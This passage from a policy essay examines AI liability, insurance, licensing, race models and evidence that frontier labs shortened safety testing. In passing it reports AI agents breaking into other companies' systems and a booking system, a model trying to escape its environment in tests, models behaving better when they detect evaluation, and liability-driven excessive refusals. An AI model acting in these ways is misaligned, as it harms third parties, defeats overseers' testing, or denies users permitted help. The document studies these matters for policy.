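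Under his framework, insurers can help most where existing pressures on a company are weakest. Customers already punish many faults that hurt them, so insurance adds little in those cases. It could add much more for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because the company can't pay for the damage, its customers may not mind the risk, and its managers may be overconfident.

Trout doubts that the market will produce this kind of insurance on its own. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, because competing insurers might relax their demands to win business, recreating the developers' race among insurers. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its customers own jointly, so that developers would help pay for each other's accidents and have a reason to monitor one another.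 He would forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because their money comes from the same corporate group.

Trout's main precedent is nuclear power, which he explored in a 2024 paper. Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American law has required nuclear operators to buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. The operator's policy covers nearly everyone who might be at fault, so victims don't have to work out whether to sue the designer, a supplier or the operator. Trout finds that insurance works best with rules like these, which direct claims to one party and don't require proof of fault.

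American reactors need a licence as well as insurance, so the precedent supports adding insurance to licensing more than it supports replacing licensing. The American fund would also cover less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the Fukushima disaster, which Japan's government put at about ¥21.5 trillion in 2016, then roughly $190 billion.

Insurers would have to set premiums for AI without a long record of accidents, and one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. If the largest available policies cover about $10 billion, as Weil says, requiring much more coverage would amount to a ban until somebody created a larger insurance pool. Some supporters of the requirement might welcome a ban. A developer that posted a bond, as Texas requires of oil drillers, would not need to find an insurer but would have to tie up its own money.

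### Permission in practice in 2026

The United States came close to licensing AI models in 2026 without passing a licensing law. A June executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these steps together as de facto licensing.

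The withdrawal showed that a government can take a leading model off the market quickly, without proving that the model has harmed anyone or working out a suitable fine. It is much weaker evidence that officials can tell which models are dangerous, because the 19 days might have been spent either fixing a serious fault or discovering that there was none.

The threat of such action may matter more than the action itself. Kahn wrote in October that the administration had presented its earlier measures as voluntary but strongly implied that companies would face limits on their releases if they refused. That month the White House went further and ordered the leading developers to disclose any known incidents of AI agents acting out of control.

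Senators have meanwhile discussed putting a power to block models into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. By mid-September they had not published a text, and the extent of the government's power was still under discussion.

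A power to block is weaker than a licence because the developer may release a model unless an official objects, rather than having to wait for approval. A slow or understaffed agency therefore lets models through. The power to demand proof would narrow the difference if officials could use it before release. The duty of care resembles the standard in a negligence case, but the government could enforce it before anyone had suffered harm.

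### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing worry most about delay. Suppose officials examine 50 models, one of which is dangerous. Releasing it would carry a 5% chance of a $200 billion disaster, an expected harm of $10 billion. Examiners have a 60% chance of catching it, so examination prevents $6 billion of expected harm. But they also wrongly hold back 10% of the 49 safe models for three months, which costs society $2 billion per model, or $9.8 billion in total, so the system does more harm than good. If the examiners held back only 5% of the safe models, the cost would fall to $4.9 billion. If they still held back 10% but corrected each mistake within a month, it would fall to about $3.3 billion. Either improvement would make the system worthwhile, so a strict deadline for decisions could help as much as better tests.

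These costs leave out the business that a delay shifts from a developer to its competitors, so the developer has reason to object even to delays that do society little harm. But if a delay lets a foreign competitor take the lead, people at home may see the lost business as a harm.

Officials may also lack the expertise to examine a frontier model. Stan reports that the senators mainly disagree about who would run the safety tests, and that Klobuchar insists developers work with government experts. One reply is to make developers prove their models are safe, as drug regulators do by requiring manufacturers to run trials. Officials then have to judge evidence, which is easier than producing it. This doesn't help if nobody knows how to design a good test, or if models behave better when they detect one. An unsafe model could then pass and give the public false confidence.

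Staged permission reduces that danger. Officials can approve a small group of users first, as they did with GPT-5.6, and withdraw permission if problems appear. American aviation regulators took a similar middle course in 2024 when they capped production of Boeing's 737 MAX.

Another worry is that companies could capture the regulator and gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Established developers might win lax standards, or strict ones that only they can afford to meet. David Sacks raised a version of this suspicion when the leading developers called for a slowdown. ARI and its co-signatories want the government to write the standards and states to keep the right to go further. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so states could not compensate if companies captured the federal regulator. Keeping lawsuits available would be another check, because juries are harder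 to lobby than an agency.

The events of June make political use the most pressing objection. An official who can block a valuable product can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as punishing a company that has criticised the government. The right to go to court is the obvious protection, but a company could lose its lead within a month and take a year to win its case. Judges would need to hear such cases within days, and officials would need to give reasons that a judge could test. Much of the evidence about cyberattacks and weapons is secret, which makes both harder.

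Requiring permission to release a model also doesn't cover its use before release. A developer whose model fails the examination could keep using it internally, which can also endanger the public. ARI's letter therefore calls for more examination before internal as well as external deployment. Officials would then need to know which unannounced models a company was running, and they could learn that only from inspectors inside the company or staff willing to tell them.

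## The case against heavy penalties

In the two-lab game, a penalty large enough to stop the race could also block a release that would do more good than harm. Critics of heavy penalties also raise objections about competition and secrecy.

### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

Suppose a developer could release a medical model now or after three more months of testing. Releasing it now would earn the developer $200 million in new profit and give users $400 million of benefit beyond what they pay. The testing would reduce expected harm by $300 million. Waiting would therefore cost $600 million to save $300 million, so the developer should release the model now. But a developer that must pay for all the harm would wait, because it would lose $200 million in profit and avoid $300 million in expected payments.

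Business stealing has the opposite effect. If an early release would also take $150 million from a rival, the developer gains $350 million and releases early. A developer that pays for exactly the harm it does tends to release too late when the benefits it doesn't collect exceed the business it takes from rivals, and too early when those benefits are smaller. There is little evidence on how large either amount is for AI.

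Heavy penalties may do more harm by making models too cautious than by delaying releases. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Developers can largely control how readily a model answers such questions. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm might make its model refuse far too often. It might also prefer business customers to the general public, because some members of the public have mental-health problems.

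Ramakrishnan thinks Weil's proposed subsidies would not solve this problem, because even a heavily subsidised developer would still save money each time the model refused. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and he doubts that a legislature would create one. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if its decision to answer was unjustified.

Supporters of strict liability can reply by narrowing it. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. Questions about medicine would stay under the ordinary rules.

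The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists technologies that developed under limited liability, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media. The list doesn't show that limited liability caused their success, and studies that measure innovation before and after a change in the law are better evidence. Vaccines also need a regulator's authorisation and American rocket launches need a licence, so those two examples support replacing liability with an approval requirement more than they support having neither.

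### When speed is worth the risk

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which some precautions are not worth taking. Two developers work through a series of steps towards a large prize. A developer that plays *safe* pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. One that plays *unsafe* skips them and moves faster, at speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers that tie share the prize. The model is evolutionary, meaning developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

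Suppose the prize is large and close, and unsafe developers are 50% faster (*s* = 1.5). These are a developer's average earnings per unit of time, where 1 is what it would earn by winning the whole prize at the safe speed:

| Setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
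| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |

At a 20% risk, both developers earn more if both skip the precautions, and both skip them. Han and colleagues call this the *innovation zone*. At 60%, the *dilemma zone*, both would earn more if both took precautions, but developers who skip them beat those who don't, so others copy them. At 90%, the *compliance zone*, the risk is high enough that taking precautions becomes the norm.

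The dilemma zone begins at *p* = 1 − 1/*s*, where the extra speed no longer makes up for the setbacks. It ends at *p* = 1 − 1/(3*s*), where safe play starts to earn more on average than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. With *s* = 1.5, the limits are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps only between these limits, since it makes the developers worse off below 33% and changes nothing above 78%.

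If the prize is far away, the profit from products along the way matters more. Han and colleagues find that developers may then be more careful than is good for them, so a government might want to encourage them to take risks.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add sanctions and rewards to the model. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, but loses some speed itself. In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe play even when they are inefficient. Suppose a sanction cuts the unsafe developer's speed by three-quarters and slows the safe developer by the same absolute amount, enough to halt it. Under the model's payoffs, developers that impose such sanctions still do better than unsafe ones once the setback risk exceeds about 56%, compared with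 78% without sanctions.

In the innovation zone, a powerful sanction that takes little to impose does harm by suppressing speed that would have benefited both developers. Rewards that help safe developers go faster don't have this effect, though they are usually less effective than sanctions in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues therefore think that rewards are the better choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions are better when it is clearly high, as it may be with new aircraft or medical products.

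These results are weaker evidence against penalties for AI than they may seem, because the model measures welfare by the developers' earnings alone. Suppose that at the 20% risk, a single disaster would wipe out both developers' gains and also hurt the public. Once the harm to the public exceeded two-thirds of the prize, the innovation zone would become a dilemma zone, where society would do better if both developers played safe but they would still prefer speed.

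The sanctions also punish developers for skipping precautions even when the danger is small, as does a fine for skipping a useless test. A developer that rarely hurts anyone rarely has to pay compensation, so the objection applies more to badly chosen rules and multiplied awards than to ordinary damages.

### Large companies, small companies and open models

Many critics think heavy liability would protect the companies it is meant to restrain. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that laws like Colorado's favour large firms because they can afford the testing, audits, lawyers and insurance, while start-ups and nonprofits generally cannot. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) sees a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which a new technology causes wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench established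 firms.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warns in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* that broad liability for developers could leave AI development to the richest companies. The firm invests in technology start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the issue. But it also says that a market built on unsafe practices could collapse in a public backlash, which would hurt its investments.

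The argument that heavy penalties hurt small companies most is strongest for costs that don't depend on a company's size. If audits, lawyers and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Damages are more proportionate, because a company with a thousandth of the users will usually cause much less harm. A small company may even have an advantage, since it can go bankrupt and leave most of a large award unpaid. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage but add another cost that small companies struggle to pay. A government that wants to protect small companies can therefore exempt them from some of the paperwork without exempting them from damages.

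Strict liability could also change who builds AI products. Kahn lists three drawbacks: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that is liable for harm caused by its customers' products has a reason to build those products itself, so that it can control the risk.

It is often hard to say who should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. Responsibility might lie with the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the cloud provider or the user.

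Solowey (2024), in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, argues against moving too much responsibility to the developer. Solowey, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises a bill that would have made AI providers liable for users' breaches of financial law with little or no proof of what the provider knew or intended. He objects that even a negligence claim depends on whether it would have made sense for the defendant to prevent the harm.

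The Future of Life Institute replies that the current system already burdens small firms. Large developers use contracts to pass liability on to smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model. Making the developer liable for catastrophic harm would help those companies, but not a small company that trains its own powerful model.

Open-weight developers, who publish a model's weights for anyone to download, have a harder problem. They can't withdraw the model, see how people use it or stop others from removing its safeguards, and many copies earn them nothing. Ramakrishnan describes a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the developer shouldn't have to pay for a wrong diagnosis unless it had reason to suspect the university would be careless.

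Liability could still encourage open release in some cases. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer's records can show who used it for a cyberattack. Victims will find it much harder to trace an attack to a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer might therefore publish the weights to make a lawsuit less likely to succeed. A negligence rule counteracts this temptation better than strict liability does, because a court can treat choosing a riskier form of release as careless.

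Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares special treatment for open models to the discredited rule that charities need not pay for the harm they cause, since giving something to the public doesn't remove the duty to take reasonable care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and closed models to the same standards, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research. Their position is persuasive for dangers that a developer could have found before publishing a model, because the developer can't fix them afterwards, but less so for harm that depends on what someone else later did to the model.

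### Rivals outside the law

A penalty that applies to only some competitors may send customers to the others. Suppose a penalty makes a domestic developer halve its expected harm from $40 to $20 per customer a year, but some customers switch to a foreign rival that the law can't reach, whose product causes $80 of expected harm per customer a year. Total harm still falls by 20% if a fifth of the developer's customers switch, but it rises by 10% if two-fifths do. The penalty increases total harm if more than a third switch.

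The result depends on how dangerous the rival's product is. If the foreign product caused only $40 of harm per customer, as the domestic one did before the penalty, switching would reduce the benefit of the penalty but could not turn it into a loss. The objection is therefore strongest when customers can switch easily and the rival is much less careful.

A country can often prevent the switching by applying the same penalties to every developer that sells in its market, wherever it is based, and barring those that won't submit to its courts or post a bond. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that put their models on the European market. Under such rules, a domestic developer has no disadvantage at home, though it may still have one abroad.

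Heavy penalties work on a foreign developer only if the market is worth keeping. A developer that earns $2 billion a year in a country will probably accept $500 million in added costs, but one that earns $300 million will leave. Its departure protects domestic developers from unfair competition but deprives customers of a product.

Controlling a market does little about models that people can download, or about attackers abroad who use foreign models. It also can't restrain a government that wants AI for its military or to gain power over other states. Han and colleagues note that national sovereignty has made treaties on climate, timber and fisheries hard to monitor and enforce. If the main danger comes from a contest between states, penalties on companies can't replace an agreement between governments. Penalties can still reduce accidents and misuse at home, provided they don't make the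 country lose a lead it needs to negotiate or defend itself.

### Reasons not to look for danger

Penalties can discourage a company from testing its own product. Tests help a developer fix faults, but the records can also help victims prove what hurt them and that the company knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that such knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages. In other dangerous industries, the threat of regulatory action often makes companies test anyway. He thinks the temptation not to test may be greater in AI because it has no comparable regulation.

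Suppose a model would cause $42 million of expected harm if released untested. Tests would reduce this to $30 million, because the developer could fix only some of the faults it found. Victims win one case in three without the test records and two in three with them. The developer expects to pay $14 million in damages if it skips the tests and $20 million if it runs them, so it skips them even though they would prevent $12 million of expected harm.

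Doubling all damages makes this worse, because the tests then add $12 million to the developer's expected bill instead of $6 million. A better remedy is for courts to hold missing tests against the developer. If victims won two cases in three whether or not the tests were run, skipping the tests would cost the developer $28 million and running them $20 million, so the developer would test.

Strict liability is at best a partial solution, because victims must still prove what caused the harm, and evidence that the company was at fault can still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan thinks it could even give companies more reason to avoid evidence that their products cause harm.

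Late reports don't always mean that a company hid something. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) recounts press reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had caused the breach at Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI disclosed only after further reporting by Reuters that the agents had broken into several other services. The first delay suggests poor monitoring, and the second may have been due to reluctance or a slow investigation. Porcaro himself favours strict liability.

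### When a warning speeds up a rival

A developer may also keep quiet about a danger for fear that a warning would spur its competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement gave defenders reason to prepare, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding doesn't claim that the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but cites OpenAI's account of starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

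In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability can publish a warning or stay silent. Dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning may infer that it is falling behind and speed up its own research, even if the warning doesn't directly disclose the laboratory's progress. This hurts an advanced laboratory most, because it could lose its lead.

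In the paper's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced. The rival benefits from speeding up only if at least 60% of the laboratories that publish warnings are advanced. A laboratory gains 4 units from a warning. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and any other loses 1. Each laboratory also loses between 0 and 12 units by preparing the warning, with every amount equally likely.

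If the rival never sped up in response to warnings, 70% of them would come from advanced laboratories, so it would benefit from speeding up. If it always sped up, many advanced laboratories would stay silent and only 44% of warnings would come from them, so it wouldn't benefit. In the stable outcome, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings, and the others report 28%.

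Governments could reward warnings, but too large a reward backfires. In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the danger only if the rival speeds up in response less than 75% of the time.

| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
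|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

In this model, a fine for silence would work much like a reward for warning, because a laboratory compares what it gets from each. If the law forced laboratories to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would react every time, and the risk of an accident in the example would rise by 0.2 points.

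A confidential channel to defenders avoids most of this problem. Ding adds one to the case with a reward of 3.25 and assumes it reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report lowers the risk by only 2 points. The rival then speeds up after just 8% of public warnings. If it reacted more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and public warnings would no longer signal a lead. The overall reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.16 points. If laboratories had to report every finding confidentially and nothing leaked, the reduction would be 0.4 points.

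The figures are illustrative, and a real rival might respond to a warning by testing its own model more carefully. The analysis also leaves out the public's interest in knowing about a danger. A regulator could partly meet that interest by publishing reports after defenders had fixed the flaw, when the news would also be less useful to competitors.

### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

The law can make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into another company's computers, and there is a one-in-four chance that anyone else will find out. If the penalty is $100 million whether or not the developer reports the break-in, hiding it costs only $25 million on average. If the penalty is $40 million for a prompt report and $200 million for a hidden incident that is later discovered, hiding it costs $50 million on average, which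 is more than reporting costs, so the developer reports.

In this example the discount strengthens deterrence, because the developer now pays $40 million for an incident that would previously have cost it $25 million on average. In general, the penalty after a report must be smaller than the penalty for hiding the incident multiplied by the chance of discovery. If that chance were one in ten, the penalty for hiding would have to exceed $400 million. The discount should come out of the fine, so that victims still receive full compensation.

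A discount can't get developers to report incidents they never noticed. The White House's October order had the same limit, since it covered only known incidents. Developers also need a reason to keep records and check them.

Some proposals offer protection from lawsuits in return for that work. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes granting immunity to companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests voluntary certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models.

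Immunity removes one reason to hide a fault, but it also weakens the incentive to fix one. Legal protection for licence holders would weaken that incentive too, and private certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. A smaller concession would protect developers from punitive damages for dangers they promptly reported and tried to fix, but leave them liable for compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules could fully solve the problem. He wants officials or independent experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate the risks properly.

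## Whether AI developers have cut testing to keep up with rivals

The argument that rivalry rushes releases depends on two factual claims, that developers test less than they otherwise would and that competitors are the reason. The second is much harder to show. Company documents are reliable for dates and embarrassing admissions, but less reliable for motives. Named witnesses risk their reputations if what they say is false. Anonymous sources may know more, but outsiders can't check how much they saw. Allegations in a lawsuit are one side's account, so they are weaker still until a court has tested them.

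### How long outside testers have had

The best public figures cover only the time that outside testers get before a launch, not the company's own tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these figures from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The table gives a selection. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the rest are OpenAI's.

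| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before; time with the model not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited experts | About 10 weeks, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
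| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
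| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The first two rows of the table give the period over which OpenAI consulted a group of experts, while the later rows give the time one organisation had for its tests. The steep fall the table seems to show since 2023 therefore compares two different measures. METR had six days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, three weeks in August 2025 and two weeks in November 2025. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models was shortest in the latest case, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

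The sample may also be unrepresentative, because many models had outside tests of unknown length. Testers who had only a week have a reason to say so, since it explains gaps in their results, but developers that allowed two months also have a reason to publicize it. Nobody knows whether short or long tests go unreported more often. As miclchen points out, access a week before launch doesn't mean a week of testing, and testers may receive an earlier version of the model than the public does.

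GPT-5 came closest to the European Union's minimum of 20 business days. METR received its first version of the model four weeks before the launch. That is exactly 20 business days if METR had access until release, but it is unclear from the public record whether it did.

The clearest sign that a tester had too little time is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The company's own record of this unfinished test is good evidence that Anthropic launched the model without results that a tester thought worth gathering. The card doesn't give Anthropic's reason for choosing that launch date.

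### What testers have said

The best-known claim about reduced testing time comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Many outlets repeated it, but their articles all rely on the same eight people. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) described them only as familiar with the matter. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they were OpenAI staff or outside testers who said they had been given "just days" for work that would normally take months. They had been given six months to test GPT-4, and some worrying capabilities had come to light only after two months.

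The sources also complained about which tests OpenAI ran. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. In these tests, testers fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on specialised data, to see how much dangerous help it could give. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. For example, its safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for a newer model. This is firmer evidence than the anonymous complaints about time because anyone can check the report.

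OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness. METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted at least 15 days, so the complaint that testers had only a few days may have been true of only some of them.

GPT-4 is also an awkward baseline for comparison. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test it in August 2022, three months before launching ChatGPT, when the company had few close competitors. Since then, competition has increased, testers have gained experience, and they can run more tests automatically. Any of these changes could explain a testing period shorter than GPT-4's six months.

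The sources blamed competition, though accounts of the article stress different rivals. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI, while TechBriefly emphasises the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers know when a deadline moves but may not know why the company's leaders moved it, so the sources' account of the lost time is more reliable than their explanation for it.

More than a year later, in July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported a similar complaint from other testers. Some had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. These testers were also anonymous, but they worked for outside organisations and their complaint wasn't limited to OpenAI.

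Suppose a set of tests needs 200,000 queries, and the connection allows 1,000 an hour, divided equally among four organisations. Each organisation would need 33 days to run the full set and would complete only 21% of it in a week. An organisation with the whole connection to itself would finish in just over eight days. More computing power alone could therefore let testers gather much more evidence without delaying a company's launch.

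Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that outside testers depend on companies' goodwill and "have to stay on their good side", which he thought explained the short testing windows and limited access. If he is right, testers have a reason to complain anonymously or not at all, and the public record may understate the problem.

### GPT-4o and Google's event

GPT-4o is the release whose timing critics most directly link to a competitor. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that Sam Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google, and that this had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

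Part of the allegation has independent support. In July 2024, more than a year before the lawsuit, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees felt pressured to rush through a new test for catastrophic risks before the launch. One person familiar with the work said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible confirmed that the tests took one week, but thought that was enough. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

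The one-week figure and the ten weeks that outside experts had refer to different work. The week covered the company's own tests for catastrophic risks, while the experts explored successive versions of the model from early March. They continued until late June, six weeks after the launch. Some of that later work may have concerned the model's new voice mode, which OpenAI released afterwards, so it doesn't prove that the company launched with essential tests unfinished.

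Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in the week of the launch. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) recounts that he publicly said product pressure had come before the company's safety culture and processes, a claim OpenAI disputed. Leike is a named witness with direct knowledge of the company, but he described a general pattern and didn't say that Google's event had set the launch date.

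The evidence is fairly good that OpenAI hurried one set of tests to meet a fixed date. The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI chose the date because of Google, but this remains an allegation. Even if it is true, more weeks of testing might not have prevented the harm described in the lawsuit, because tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks would provide little evidence of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager over several months.

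### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google and other developers had promised to be open about their safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that Google was launching models faster to keep up with the industry. But Doshi also said that Google had already tested the model for safety, considered the release experimental, and would publish the report when the model became generally available.

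Here a named official gave competition as a reason for speed, which is better evidence of motive than the GPT-4o lawsuit offers. However, the public can see only that Google published late. If Doshi's account is right, the company did the tests in time and delayed only the writing or publication. Late publication still matters because outsiders can't object to a poor test until they read about it, and by then people are already using the model.

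### Rules that refer to rivals

Company safety policies give firmer evidence that rivalry affects what developers are willing to promise. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

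OpenAI reasoned that a competitor's unprotected system would already have raised the danger, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already use one unprotected model to write malicious code, a second helps them little. The reasoning is much weaker for systems that act against their developer's wishes, because each one adds its own danger. If two companies have agents that might break into other people's computers, the risk is roughly twice what it would be with one.

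If several companies adopted such clauses, the least careful developer could weaken the safeguards of all the others. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether they have been met. It didn't publicly rely on the clause when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) defends the release by describing the model's own safeguards. By then the company was rewriting the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the rewrite as an admission that the framework was out of date.

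Anthropic's revision of February 2026 went further by withdrawing the company's promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. In the new policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Voss reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine a more commercial reason: competitive pressure and the company's need for flexibility to remain viable. Voss's account of the interview is secondhand, so the quoted policy is better evidence.

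The policy's argument resembles Tan's model of the race to deploy, so it too is weaker if the company that pauses is well ahead. It is also weaker if others would pause too, and it suits a company that would rather not pause. Whatever the motive, both companies have written that competitors' actions can affect how much caution they promise. Neither document shows that a company skipped a test for this reason.

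*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes an equally general warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki is a named, well-placed source, and he was criticising an industry in which his own company is a leader. But he was writing mainly about the speed of development, which can be too fast even if labs fully test every release.

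### Releases held back

OpenAI has also delayed releases and cancelled one. In July 2025 it postponed, for the second time, a model whose weights it planned to publish. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes Altman, who announced a week before the planned date that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) notes that he also said published weights cannot be taken back. The model came out in early August.

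Delaying GPT-6 Astra was a harder choice, because it was OpenAI's most capable model and Anthropic was a close competitor. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it was slowing the model's development because of the cyberattack risk, and released it on 3 September. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards in between. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

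These figures come from OpenAI and cover situations that its testers thought of, but they suggest that the company used the time for substantive work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its existing safeguards sufficient and saw no need to pause. It added that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules while both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore slowed down without waiting for its main rival to do the same.

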